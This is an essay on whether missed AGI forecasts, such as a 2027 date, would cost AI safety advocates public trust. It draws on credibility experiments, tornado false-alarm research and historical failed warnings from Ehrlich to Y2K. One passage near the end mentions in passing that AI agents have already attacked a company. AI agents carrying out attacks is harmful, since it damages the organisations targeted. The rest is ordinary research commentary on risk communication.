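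However, judging calibration takes effort, because the listener has to remember how sure the speaker was and compare that with the result. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* describes four experiments with adults and with children aged five and six. Both groups took account of a speaker's confidence and accuracy, but only the adults judged speakers less credible when their confidence did not match their accuracy. Adults made less use of calibration when they had to do a second task at the same time. People who read about a missed AGI date while scrolling through the news are similarly distracted, and some will probably notice only that the forecaster was wrong.

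Kreps and Kriner also studied what happened when scientists reversed their COVID-19 projections. A reversal could shrink the support gained by playing down uncertainty, or even leave trust in science lower than it would have been. They found that criticism from Democratic politicians reduced trust more than criticism from Republicans, possibly because Americans expected Democrats to side with the scientists and were more surprised when they didn't. If so, Toner criticising a failed 2027 forecast could do more damage than Sacks mocking it.

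### Words, numbers and the direction of the error

Jenkins and colleagues examined whether the wording of a forecast affects how much credibility its author loses. In the first of their three experiments, 291 people read an expert's forecast about whether lava from a volcano would travel 3.5 kilometres. One group read that this was "unlikely", one read that it had a "20% likelihood", and two read both expressions in different orders. They rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had gone further, and then rated the expert again.

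The expert lost credibility in every group, but most with "unlikely" and least with "20% likelihood". Credibility fell significantly more with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone, but not with "20% likelihood (unlikely)". In the second experiment, with 243 people and forecasts of fire and flood, a range of 10–30% protected the expert's credibility as well as a single figure did. In the third, with 246 people, narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference.

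A forecaster can therefore give a fairly wide range without losing more credibility afterwards. Although the wording affected credibility, it had no clear overall effect on whether people would evacuate a city or how much they would pay for home insurance.

These results do not apply directly to missed AGI dates, because Jenkins and colleagues studied experts who called an event unlikely and then saw it happen. A forecaster who misses an AGI date makes the opposite error. The same team's earlier *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* tested both errors and found that giving a number protected the forecaster's credibility only when the stated probability was low, so saying "80%" instead of "likely" did not help.

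Other psychologists repeated the comparison in two experiments with a fictional stock adviser and 859 participants, and also included forecasts that turned out well. When the stock rose, participants found the adviser much more credible if he had said "about a 20% chance" rather than "unlikely". When it didn't rise, they found "unlikely" more credible. At high probabilities, the wording made no difference in either case.

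| Stated chance | What happens | Wording that leaves the speaker more credible | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The event happens | Number | A sceptic gives AGI by 2027 a 20% chance, and it arrives |
| Low | It does not happen | Word ("unlikely") | A researcher gives extinction a 10% chance, and humanity survives |
| High | The event happens | No difference | A forecaster calls AGI likely in 2027, and it arrives |
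| High | It does not happen | No difference | A forecaster calls AGI likely in 2027, and it does not arrive |

The best explanation for these results is that people treat a forecast as advice. "Unlikely to rise" is a recommendation not to buy, so the adviser gets credit when the price stays flat. "A 20% chance of rising" directs attention to the rise, so people are less sure what the adviser wanted them to do and give little credit when the price stays flat. Hubinger's figure of above 10% has the same weakness. If everyone is still alive in 2036, he may get less credit than if he had said "extinction is unlikely", though that wording would have been a poor warning.

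The stock experiments are also a good reason not to rely on words alone. When asked for percentages, participants put "unlikely" at 48% on average and "likely" at 63%. Many readers may therefore have taken the AI Futures Project's "likely" for 2027 to mean only slightly better than even odds. Others will have taken it as a promise, and the group can't know how many people read it each way. A number would at least give critics and defenders the same claim to argue about.

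### Messages about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more than catastrophe in every case.

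This is evidence against part of Marcus's complaint that talk of AGI distracts from more ordinary dangers. The public seems able to worry about both, at least just after reading a headline. Legislators have limited time for hearings and bills, so they might still neglect one problem while working on the other. The result also means that campaigners who leave out extinction to protect the campaign against present harms may lose support for no benefit.

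Hoes and Gilardi did not tell participants that a predicted date had passed, and neither did the researchers in the other experiments described here. A direct test could begin in 2027. Researchers would give a large sample of people the same warning from the same scientist, but randomly vary whether it included a date and how confident it was. One group would read that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027, a second that there is an 80% chance it will, and a third that there is a 25% chance. A fourth group would see no date. The researchers would then ask about worry, trust in the scientist, trust in a colleague who had named no date, and support for a specific law, such as compulsory outside testing.

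If 2027 ended without AGI, the researchers would remind the same people in January 2028 of what they had read and repeat the questions. They would also question a group that had read nothing, to estimate how much opinion had moved for other reasons, such as an accident involving AI. Half of each group that read a warning could also see it as a newspaper headline without its probability, which is how most people would encounter it. The answers about the colleague would measure spillover, and the answers about the law would show whether losing trust reduces support for it.

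The effects could be small, so the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. If 40% dropped out during the year, they would have to start with about 2,600 in each group.

A quicker version could use a prediction that has already failed, such as Musk's for the end of 2025. Researchers could show all participants his forecast, tell only half of them that it had failed, and then ask everyone about AI risk. People have strong opinions about Musk, so the results might not apply to a little-known scientist's forecast, but the researchers would not have to wait for 2028 or ask anyone to imagine the future.

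### How advocates disagree

The Effective Altruism Forum contributor who searched for failed predictions of catastrophe in 2025 thought some accusations of crying wolf were inevitable, but still wanted AI safety advocates to hedge and acknowledge uncertainty to make those accusations harder for opponents to use.

A commenter replied that hedged messages rarely produce urgent political action, and that people don't use the careful language of AI safety forums in everyday politics, let alone to call for an emergency response. The commenter thought that short public messages should sound confident, with the detail available to anyone who wanted it. The commenter expected overconfidence to damage credibility only among technical AI experts, and thought the general public and policymakers now mattered more. The commenter also doubted that enough public support would ever come from everyone reading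 sober, well-reasoned posts at just the right moment.

The experiments support the commenter's view for the period before the predicted date. Confident witnesses were more credible at first, and playing down uncertainty about COVID-19 raised support for policy. If a legislature passes a lasting law in 2027, its supporters may not care much what people think of the forecasters in 2028. But AI regulation will need budgets, inspectors and amendments for many years after any first law, and opponents could use a failed forecast to argue for repeal.

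The commenter was probably wrong that only experts would notice overconfidence. The people who turned against the confident witness had no relevant expertise, and the volcano experiment recruited ordinary adults online. However, the experimenters told participants in both studies about the error. Most voters will learn of a missed AGI date only if somebody tells them, and by then they may not remember how confident the forecaster was. Much of the public could therefore fail to notice overconfidence, as the commenter expected, because they aren't paying attention.

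The forum contributor's advice is sound for anyone who must keep an audience's trust for years, but it needs to be more specific. The experiments give little support for using "may", "could" and "likely", which people interpret in very different ways. They give more support for stating a probability or a bounded range, and for putting it first. *AI 2027* did nearly the opposite by putting a year in the title and the distribution in the supporting material. By analogy with "unlikely (20% likelihood)", readers probably remembered the year and gave the team little credit for the distribution.

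Hedging will also help less if journalists leave out the hedge when they report a forecast. None of these experiments tested forecasts that a journalist had shortened, as The Irish Times appears to have done with Coxon's and Hubinger's statements. A speaker can reduce that risk by putting the probability and the date in the same short sentence, so that anyone quoting the date has to cut the sentence to omit the probability.

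Unlike the contributor and the commenter, Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project publish specific probabilities for specific years, grade themselves in public and accept that people may laugh at them. This suits an audience that judges calibration, as MacCoun and colleagues found adults do when they have time to think. A congressional aide who looks up the 35–65% range for AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 will see that a miss was always quite possible.

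The approach is riskier with a less attentive audience. Saying "80%" instead of "likely" does not protect a forecaster when the predicted event doesn't happen, and in the salting game, probabilities lost their advantage when people saw the large errors first. The group's best protection is to make sure people see some of its more accurate forecasts before the end of 2027. Its record on benchmarks and revenue is reasonable, but hardly anyone outside the field has read the grades.

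## Field studies of false alarms in weather and disaster warnings

The best field evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes from weather warnings, especially US tornado warnings. The National Weather Service records the area and time each warning covered and whether a tornado touched down there. Researchers can match these records with casualties or survey answers from the same counties. Nobody has comparable records for warnings about technology.

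The basic measure is the false-alarm ratio, the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings. If a forecaster issues 20 warnings and tornadoes follow five of them, the ratio is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts the actual American ratio at 74% over five years. The ratio ignores tornadoes that strike without warning, so a forecaster could lower it by warning less often, even while missing more tornadoes.

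### Studies that found an effect

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, a ratio one standard deviation higher raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. They estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

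These are large effects, but casualties are only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings. Places with many false alarms might also have weaker houses or storms that are harder to see coming, and a statistical model can adjust only for the differences it includes.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined trust in the National Weather Service. An earlier version, presented in 2013, used an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. People who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a warning. Their impressions of its accuracy depended partly on what had happened where they lived. However, people who already distrust an agency may also remember more of its mistakes, and people may not do in a real storm what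 they say they would do in a survey.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews asking people what they had done in response to a real warning. The interviews covered 17 weather events, and each took place within about a month of the event. The researchers compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over roughly three years. Their results imply that the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter about 39% lower, where the ratio was ten percentage points higher.

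Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct statistical evidence of a link between false alarms and protective behaviour, but urged considerable caution about it. The response rate was only 11%, and 31% of the people interviewed were over 65, compared with an average of 13% across the counties. Everyone in a county also has the same false-alarm ratio, so the study in effect compares 17 places, which may differ in other ways that affect whether people take shelter.

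### Studies that found little or none

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran. Both came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) drew on interviews with 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach less than two weeks after Fran. It found that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that about three-quarters had made the same choice both times. Fran was the stronger storm, so even more people might have left if Bertha had not been a false alarm, but the false alarm clearly had not led most residents to ignore the next order.

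In interviews, 21% of residents said they would stay for the next hurricane. Only a few of them mentioned false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81% of them had stayed for both Bertha and Fran.

Dow and Cutter reported a significant fall in officials' credibility, although they had not interviewed the same people before Hurricane Bertha. Between 6% and 8% of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15–18% for the Weather Channel. Among those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned an official order. Residents still took hurricanes seriously, but they got their information elsewhere. If the same happened in AI safety, the public could remain worried about AI while ignoring the people who first warned about it.

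In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in 2016. On average, participants thought 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms. The actual figure for their counties was about 87% over the previous five years, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. The correlation between perceived and actual ratios was almost zero.

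Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether participants said they had acted on a past warning. People who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted, and so were people who thought the alerts were accurate. Lim and colleagues found this puzzling. One possible explanation is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and are also readier to take shelter.

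Fifty-eight percent of participants agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow the directions, while 38% agreed that it would make them second-guess later warnings. Participants reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Lim and colleagues concluded that a forecaster who is unsure whether to issue a tornado warning should issue it.

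That advice depends on people remembering what they did, sometimes long after the event. Most of the counties also had such high false-alarm ratios that the surveys provide little evidence about how people behave where warnings are usually right.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. People seldom know the false-alarm ratio where they live. In the telephone survey, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 out of 10, even though the actual ratio was above 50% in most areas. Of the two, only the actual ratio predicted what respondents did.

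Flood studies from Japan have mixed results too. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu and also found no significant relationship between actual and perceived false alarm ratios. People who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate, though this effect was weaker among those who felt positively about false alarms. But *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, which covered 419 residents of Chiba during a tropical storm in 2023, found that the perceived ratio had no significant effect on any kind of protective action.

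| Study | Hazard | Where the actual ratio was higher | Where people perceived a higher ratio or more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Tornadoes | More deaths and injuries | – |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Tornadoes | – | Less trust, and less willingness to act |
| Trainor and colleagues | Tornadoes | Less protective action | No significant effect |
| Lim and colleagues | Tornadoes | No significant effect | Slightly more protective action |
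| *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* | Floods in Kyushu | – | Less evacuation |
| *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* | Floods in Chiba | – | No significant effect |

The actual ratio could affect even people who are unaware of it. They may have picked up habits from neighbours who no longer go to the cellar, or they may distrust the warnings but not want to tell an interviewer. The ratio may also have no effect and just happen to be high where people shelter less for other reasons.

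Near misses also complicate the measurements. Officials count a tornado warning as false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area, but a resident who sees wrecked houses two miles beyond the boundary may conclude that the warning was right. If a tornado strikes the far end of the warned area, officials count the warning as correct, though many residents will have seen only rain. Hurricanes Bertha and Fran missed South Carolina but hit North Carolina, so evacuees had good reason to think the danger had been real. That may be why the two evacuations did so little to discourage people from evacuating again.

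People sometimes criticise a warning because little damage followed, even when the forecast was correct. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) describes an evacuation in Wellington, New Zealand, ahead of a powerful swell. The swell came, and one buoy recorded a wave of about ten metres, but there was little damage on shore. Journalists and social media users then asked whether the authorities had overreacted, although the scientists had been right about the waves. AI forecasters could face the same criticism in 2028 if the models are as capable as they predicted but most people's lives have hardly changed.

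Explaining false alarms afterwards might help. Eaves and colleagues conclude from the research that false alarms do not make people less likely to respond properly, provided they understand the basis for the warning. That conclusion is more reassuring than the tornado studies justify. Eaves and colleagues recommend public reviews after each emergency, which California already requires. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) also advises agencies to limit scepticism by being open. The National Weather Service has no system for telling people that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why, so the American studies mostly show how people respond when they get no explanation. None of the studies here compared people who received an explanation with people who did not.

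Forecasters also lose trust when they miss a disaster, which the false-alarm ratio doesn't measure. Lim and colleagues report that forecasters issue warnings for about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, and that in Ripberger's work both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust. Residents of two counties with the same ratio may therefore have very different opinions of their forecasters, depending on how many tornadoes arrived without warning. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning time had about equally large effects on casualties, so they doubted that the weather service could save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

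AI experts also risk losing public trust by staying silent. If they kept quiet to protect their reputations and a catastrophe followed, people would have a much better reason to distrust them than if they had predicted a date and been wrong.

### How far this applies to AGI predictions

The counties in the southeastern surveys averaged between 12 and 13 tornado warnings in five years. With a false-alarm ratio of 87%, roughly one warning every three years was correct. Residents could judge the system on many cases, including an occasional success. Most people will hear of only a few AGI predictions, and several of the best known fall due within weeks of each other at the end of 2027. If they fail together, the public may count them as one large false alarm. The two South Carolina evacuations are closer in number to the AGI predictions, and people there kept responding while the officials lost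 credibility.

Repeated estimates of the chance of catastrophe are more like tornado warnings. If researchers issued an estimate every few months and no catastrophe followed, the tornado studies would be a better guide to the result, though their findings conflict.

Residents also usually know the same day whether the tornado they were warned about came, and a forecaster who was wrong can make a correct forecast within a month or so. Anthropic's March 2025 prediction can only be judged about two years after it was made. Many people will have forgotten it by then, which reduces the damage. But those who remember may wait years for the company's next chance to be right about something equally important, and they will make decisions about AI in the meantime.

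People disagree about what counts as a false alarm even for tornadoes, which are much easier to identify than AGI. Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that forecasters should not have issued, and some of this group accused the forecasters of lying. Nearly 9% could not give a definition. People who trusted their local forecasters more also thought false alarms were rarer.

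People will disagree much more about whether AGI has arrived than about whether a tornado struck, so supporters of AI safety may call a prediction of AGI by 2027 a near miss while opponents call it a failure. If trust shapes perceptions of AI forecasts as it seems to shape perceptions of tornado warnings, the same outcome could leave supporters' confidence almost intact and confirm what opponents already believed. People who had not yet taken a side could change their opinions most.

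Responding to a tornado warning takes very little of each person's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under such warnings between 1996 and 2004, at a cost of $2.7 billion. That is less than an hour per person each year, and many people will have ignored the warnings. Evacuating for a hurricane is more disruptive, as when the only road off Hilton Head jammed during Hurricane Bertha, but most people are home within days.

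The losses from a false alarm about AGI depend on how governments respond to the warning. If they do almost nothing before the end of 2027, the public will lose almost nothing and have little to resent. If they halt the training of new models for a year, companies will lose sales and customers will wait longer for better products. People who take shelter after a tornado warning feel relieved when they come out because they feared for their lives, but an investor whose company missed a year of growth is unlikely to feel grateful. Campaigners who win the most expensive precautions therefore have the most to lose if the danger doesn't appear, even if the precautions prevented it.

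AGI predictions differ most from weather warnings in who makes them. The National Weather Service is a public agency with no product to sell, and people can compare its forecasts with the actual weather every day. AGI predictions come from companies, campaigners and small research groups whose motives critics already question. *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards*, a systematic review, reports that people who distrust official warnings have weaker intentions to protect themselves. An AI forecaster who starts with less trust than a weather service has less trust left after a mistake.

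Even public agencies lose some of their protection when warnings become political. In April 2026 several councils in New Zealand declared emergencies before a cyclone, and one mayor refused to join them, suggesting that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues call the result "institutional trust fatigue", meaning that people react to the institution more than to its record of false alarms. If AI warnings have already become political in this way, a missed AGI date may change fewer minds than the tornado studies suggest, because many listeners will already have chosen a side. It would still give those who had rejected the warnings a good argument for persuading everyone else.

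South Carolinians who no longer trusted the governor could watch the Weather Channel instead. A legislator who stops trusting AI forecasters has fewer alternatives, because AI companies control most of the evidence and many of the outsiders who have seen it belong to the same small community as the forecasters.

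## Past warnings whose dates passed

Tornado warnings are frequent and easy to obey, whereas people who warn about AGI are asking governments to take expensive action over something that has never happened. Four famous warnings from the past sixty years are more similar to AGI warnings: Paul Ehrlich's predictions of famine, the 1976 American campaign against swine flu, the Y2K computer bug, and the fear that tiny self-copying machines would consume the living world. None of the predicted disasters happened, but the forecasters and the policies they wanted fared very differently.

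### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich was a butterfly specialist at Stanford when he published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. In the prologue, quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), he wrote unconditionally that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Elsewhere in the book he called his scenarios possibilities, not predictions, but he was less careful in public. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* reports that he told CBS News in 1970 that "the end" would come within 15 years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity.

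The book's title caused Ehrlich the same trouble that the title *AI 2027* has caused its authors. He and his wife and co-author, Anne, wanted to call the book *Population, Resources, and Environment*. Their publisher and the head of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, thought that was too heavy and borrowed a title from a pamphlet. Ehrlich hated it but admitted that it attracted attention. He later said he would have left the book's scenarios out, because people kept quoting them as predictions.

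Famines did strike India, Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa in the 1970s. A widely accepted count puts the deaths at four to five million, mostly because of war. The predicted "hundreds of millions" of deaths would mean at least 200 million, or at least 40 times as many. The world's death rate did not jump, and the share of people who were hungry fell from about one in four to one in ten over the following decades, while the population more than doubled.

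In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who expected human ingenuity to overcome shortages, bet Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of five metals (chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten). The loser would pay the change in their price after inflation. By 1990 the metals had lost more than half their value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Stanford Professor known for the book ‘The Population Bomb’ dead at 93*.

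Simon may have been lucky. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008, and Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. The decade the two men bet on was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich. However, the periods overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades, as well as a bet on the whole century. Metal prices also rise and fall with recessions, cartels and speculation, so a win for either man would have been weak evidence about whether people would starve.

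Opponents of environmental regulation used the result anyway. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, many commentators argued after Simon's win that apocalyptic environmental warnings were wrong. Most environmental economics textbooks came to include the story, and some political writers treated it as proof that scarcity was not a serious problem. Paul Sabin, who wrote a history of the bet, told The Daily Beast that the quarrel helped create the divide between environmentalists and their critics. People could likewise cite a failed AGI prediction for decades as evidence against claims that the prediction did not test.

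Ehrlich's career hardly suffered. In 1990, the year he paid Simon, he won a MacArthur Fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, according to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). The Crafoord committee was honouring his research on fragmented populations, which did not depend on his famine predictions. Stanford Magazine adds that *60 Minutes* still featured him in 2023. Simon complained in 1995 that the doomsayers had been wrong for 25 years yet kept gaining influence. But critics still held the failed predictions against Ehrlich, and Reason's headline called him a "false prophet" when he died in March 2026.

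John Holdren, who had helped choose the metals, was questioned about his old forecasts in 2009, after Barack Obama nominated him as science adviser. Physics Today reports that Senator David Vitter asked at the hearing whether a prediction from nearly four decades earlier had been responsible. Vitter then raised a 1986 article, attributed to Holdren, about global warming killing a billion people by 2020. Holdren called that unlikely but possible. The Senate confirmed him in March, after a delay that AIP's *Senate Confirms Holdren as new OSTP Director* (2009) attributes to an unrelated dispute over Cuba. An AI researcher who predicted AGI in 2027 can probably expect similar questions at a future confirmation hearing, but may still be confirmed.

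Governments adopted much of the population control that Ehrlich wanted. In the 1970s and 1980s, many Indian states required sterilisation from people who wanted water, electricity or ration cards, and doctors sterilised more than eight million people in 1975 alone. China's one-child policy led to forced abortions on an enormous scale. Ehrlich supported sterilisation campaigns but did not advocate this brutality, and the World Bank and several large charities also promoted population control. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, nevertheless says that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. These programmes continued after the 1970s ended without the catastrophe he had predicted. Indian voters had already removed Indira Gandhi's government in 1977, partly because of forced sterilisation, and Ehrlich's missed date had little to do with their decision.

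### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a new influenza virus killed a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and infected more than 200 other soldiers. It resembled the virus that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed at least half a million Americans. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country before the next winter. President Gerald Ford agreed in March, and Congress provided $135 million.

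The scientists had never claimed that a pandemic was likely. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the programme for the government and published *The Swine Flu Affair* in 1978, found that experts' private estimates had ranged from about 2% to 20%. Officials dropped the uncertainty as they passed the estimate up through the government. The health secretary's note to the White House budget office said projections showed that the virus would kill a million Americans in 1976. The Irish Times exaggerated Hubinger's estimate about AI in much the same way, but in the swine flu case officials exaggerated to other officials, with no journalist involved.

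Acting on even the lowest estimate was defensible, because a 2% chance of half a million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 lives. But the government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread, as the vaccine pioneer Albert Sabin came to recommend. Instead, it began vaccinating in October and reached more than 40 million people. No pandemic came, but doctors found roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated, and the government suspended the programme in December.

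Sencer lost his job as head of the CDC in February 1977, but the agency kept its purpose because it has to respond to ordinary influenza every winter. The government resumed vaccinating people at high risk from flu that same month. When another swine-origin virus caused a real pandemic in 2009, federal officials still prepared to vaccinate, but this time they ordered vaccine first and decided later whether to use it, while watching closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome.

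As with population control, the precaution did more damage than the failure of the predicted epidemic to arrive. Had the vaccine been harmless, many people would probably remember the 1976 programme as an expensive but sensible precaution. A pause in AI development would not paralyse anyone, but its costs would fall on identifiable companies and workers, who would be the first to question it in 2028 if AGI had not arrived.

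### The year 2000

Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might read the year 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian engineer, brought the problem to wide attention in 1993 with the *Computerworld* article "Doomsday 2000". Predictions ranged from billing errors to the collapse of civilisation. Edward Yardeni, a respected Wall Street economist, put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70%.

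Unlike AGI, the Y2K bug had a date that nobody could dispute, and engineers could test a system by moving its clock forward. The Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs. The date passed without a recession, but the United States lost the use of some spy-satellite data for several hours, and a fault in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

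People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from fixes that foreign suppliers had already made.

Yardeni admitted his mistake and remained a prominent market analyst. De Jager announced in 1999, well before the deadline, that the worst was no longer likely, but he still spent years answering the charge that he had promoted a hoax. John Koskinen coordinated the American repairs, which were meant to keep systems running. The systems kept running, and he later headed the Internal Revenue Service.

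The repairs were complete before anyone could call the warning a hoax, so the accusation could not undo the policy. AI safety is unlikely to have that advantage. No single repair would make all later AI systems safe, so its supporters will have to ask for money and laws again after any failed prediction.

### Self-replicating machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He warned that if such machines could copy themselves and escaped control, they might reduce the living world to dust within days, a possibility that became known as "grey goo". Drexler gave no date, but in *Wired* in April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote that the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. Joy wanted scientists to give up research that was too dangerous,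 including some nanotechnology.

No assembler of the kind Joy feared existed by 2020, but by then few people still expected one. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had argued publicly that such machines were impossible and accused Drexler of frightening children. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering concluded that self-replicating machines were too remote a prospect to concern regulators. The same year, Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", because useful assemblers would not need to copy themselves.

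Drexler lost influence over the field he had popularised, while Joy became a technology investor. In December 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology research, the opposite of what Joy had wanted. Regulators did address a smaller danger, that very fine particles might harm people who breathed or absorbed them, and the European Union now requires cosmetics makers to label ingredients made of such particles.

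The fear of grey goo had mostly faded some 16 years before Joy's deadline, so a missed date cannot be the reason. Experts had rejected the mechanism, and nobody could point to even a small accident with a self-copying machine. AI safety is in a stronger position on both counts, because leading researchers take the danger seriously and AI agents have already attacked a company.

### Climate deadlines

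In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them (61%) had expired, and all 48 had been wrong, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, Carnegie Mellon. The average time to the predicted catastrophe barely changed, from 22 years in the 11 predictions made before 2000 to 21 years in the 68 made later.

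Many of the deadlines were shorter than that average. At least 37 of the 68 newer predictions had expired, even assuming all 11 older ones had too, and none of the newer ones was more than about 20 years old. According to the summary, Ehrlich repeatedly predicted environmental collapse with great certainty, and the then Prince Charles set a new deadline when an old one had passed.

Rode and Fischbeck found that about 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty over the date. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their predictions, and other people in fewer than half of theirs. Predictions without uncertainty had a larger presence online, so the public was more likely to come across them. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty more than against science. This is discouraging for AI forecasters who publish full probability distributions, because their forecasts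 may get less attention.

The two researchers conclude that repeated failed forecasts can undermine trust in the underlying science, even when it is sound. Forecasting that the sea will warm is different from forecasting that a city will drown, because people can build defences or move. If campaigners combine the two forecasts for effect and the city survives, listeners may doubt the warming as well. The researchers propose that forecasters "think small" by making regular short-term forecasts, so that people can learn how far to trust them.

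Their evidence about credibility is much thinner than their evidence about dates, since they report no measurement of anyone's trust. Every expired prediction was also almost certain to be wrong, because nobody would be publishing journal articles about the predictions if civilisation had collapsed. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, when many of these dates had already passed. They could rely on temperature records and a permanent United Nations panel of scientists, neither of which depended on the failed predictions. Trust might still have been higher without those predictions, but nobody can observe that.

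The predicted time until AGI has not stayed constant. Herbert Simon gave it twenty years in 1965 and Vinge gave it thirty in 1993, whereas several of today's forecasters give it one. A forecast that keeps getting shorter is more consistent with AGI actually approaching than one that stays at twenty years, but if it is wrong, the forecasters will be embarrassed sooner.

### How believers behave afterwards

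Critics sometimes compare AI forecasters to a doomsday cult and predict that failed predictions will only make them more fervent. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Her followers expected flying saucers to rescue them beforehand.

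No saucers came. Early that morning Martin received a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the three psychologists, members who had avoided publicity then telephoned newspapers and sought converts. The psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts. In their account, people who had given up a great deal for the belief and had fellow believers around them would relieve the discomfort by persuading others.

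Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, checked this account against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found it largely false. The group had been recruiting for months. In August, Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers. The researchers' own notes also describe him pressing five teenage visitors to believe they were among the chosen. On Christmas Day an observer saw no sign of recruitment. The group soon dissolved, and by 1955 Martin was telling a UFO magazine that she had never really expected a saucer to collect her.

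The researchers had also helped produce the behaviour they reported. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he said this.

Part of Kelly's evidence that the leaders gave up the prophecy is that they never mentioned it in later writings, but they could have kept quiet out of embarrassment. Still, his conclusion fits studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, which found that failed predictions did not increase recruitment and in some cases reduced it. Other scholars maintain that religious groups often survive such failures. Kelly answers that surviving groups are over-represented because groups that collapse leave less behind to study.

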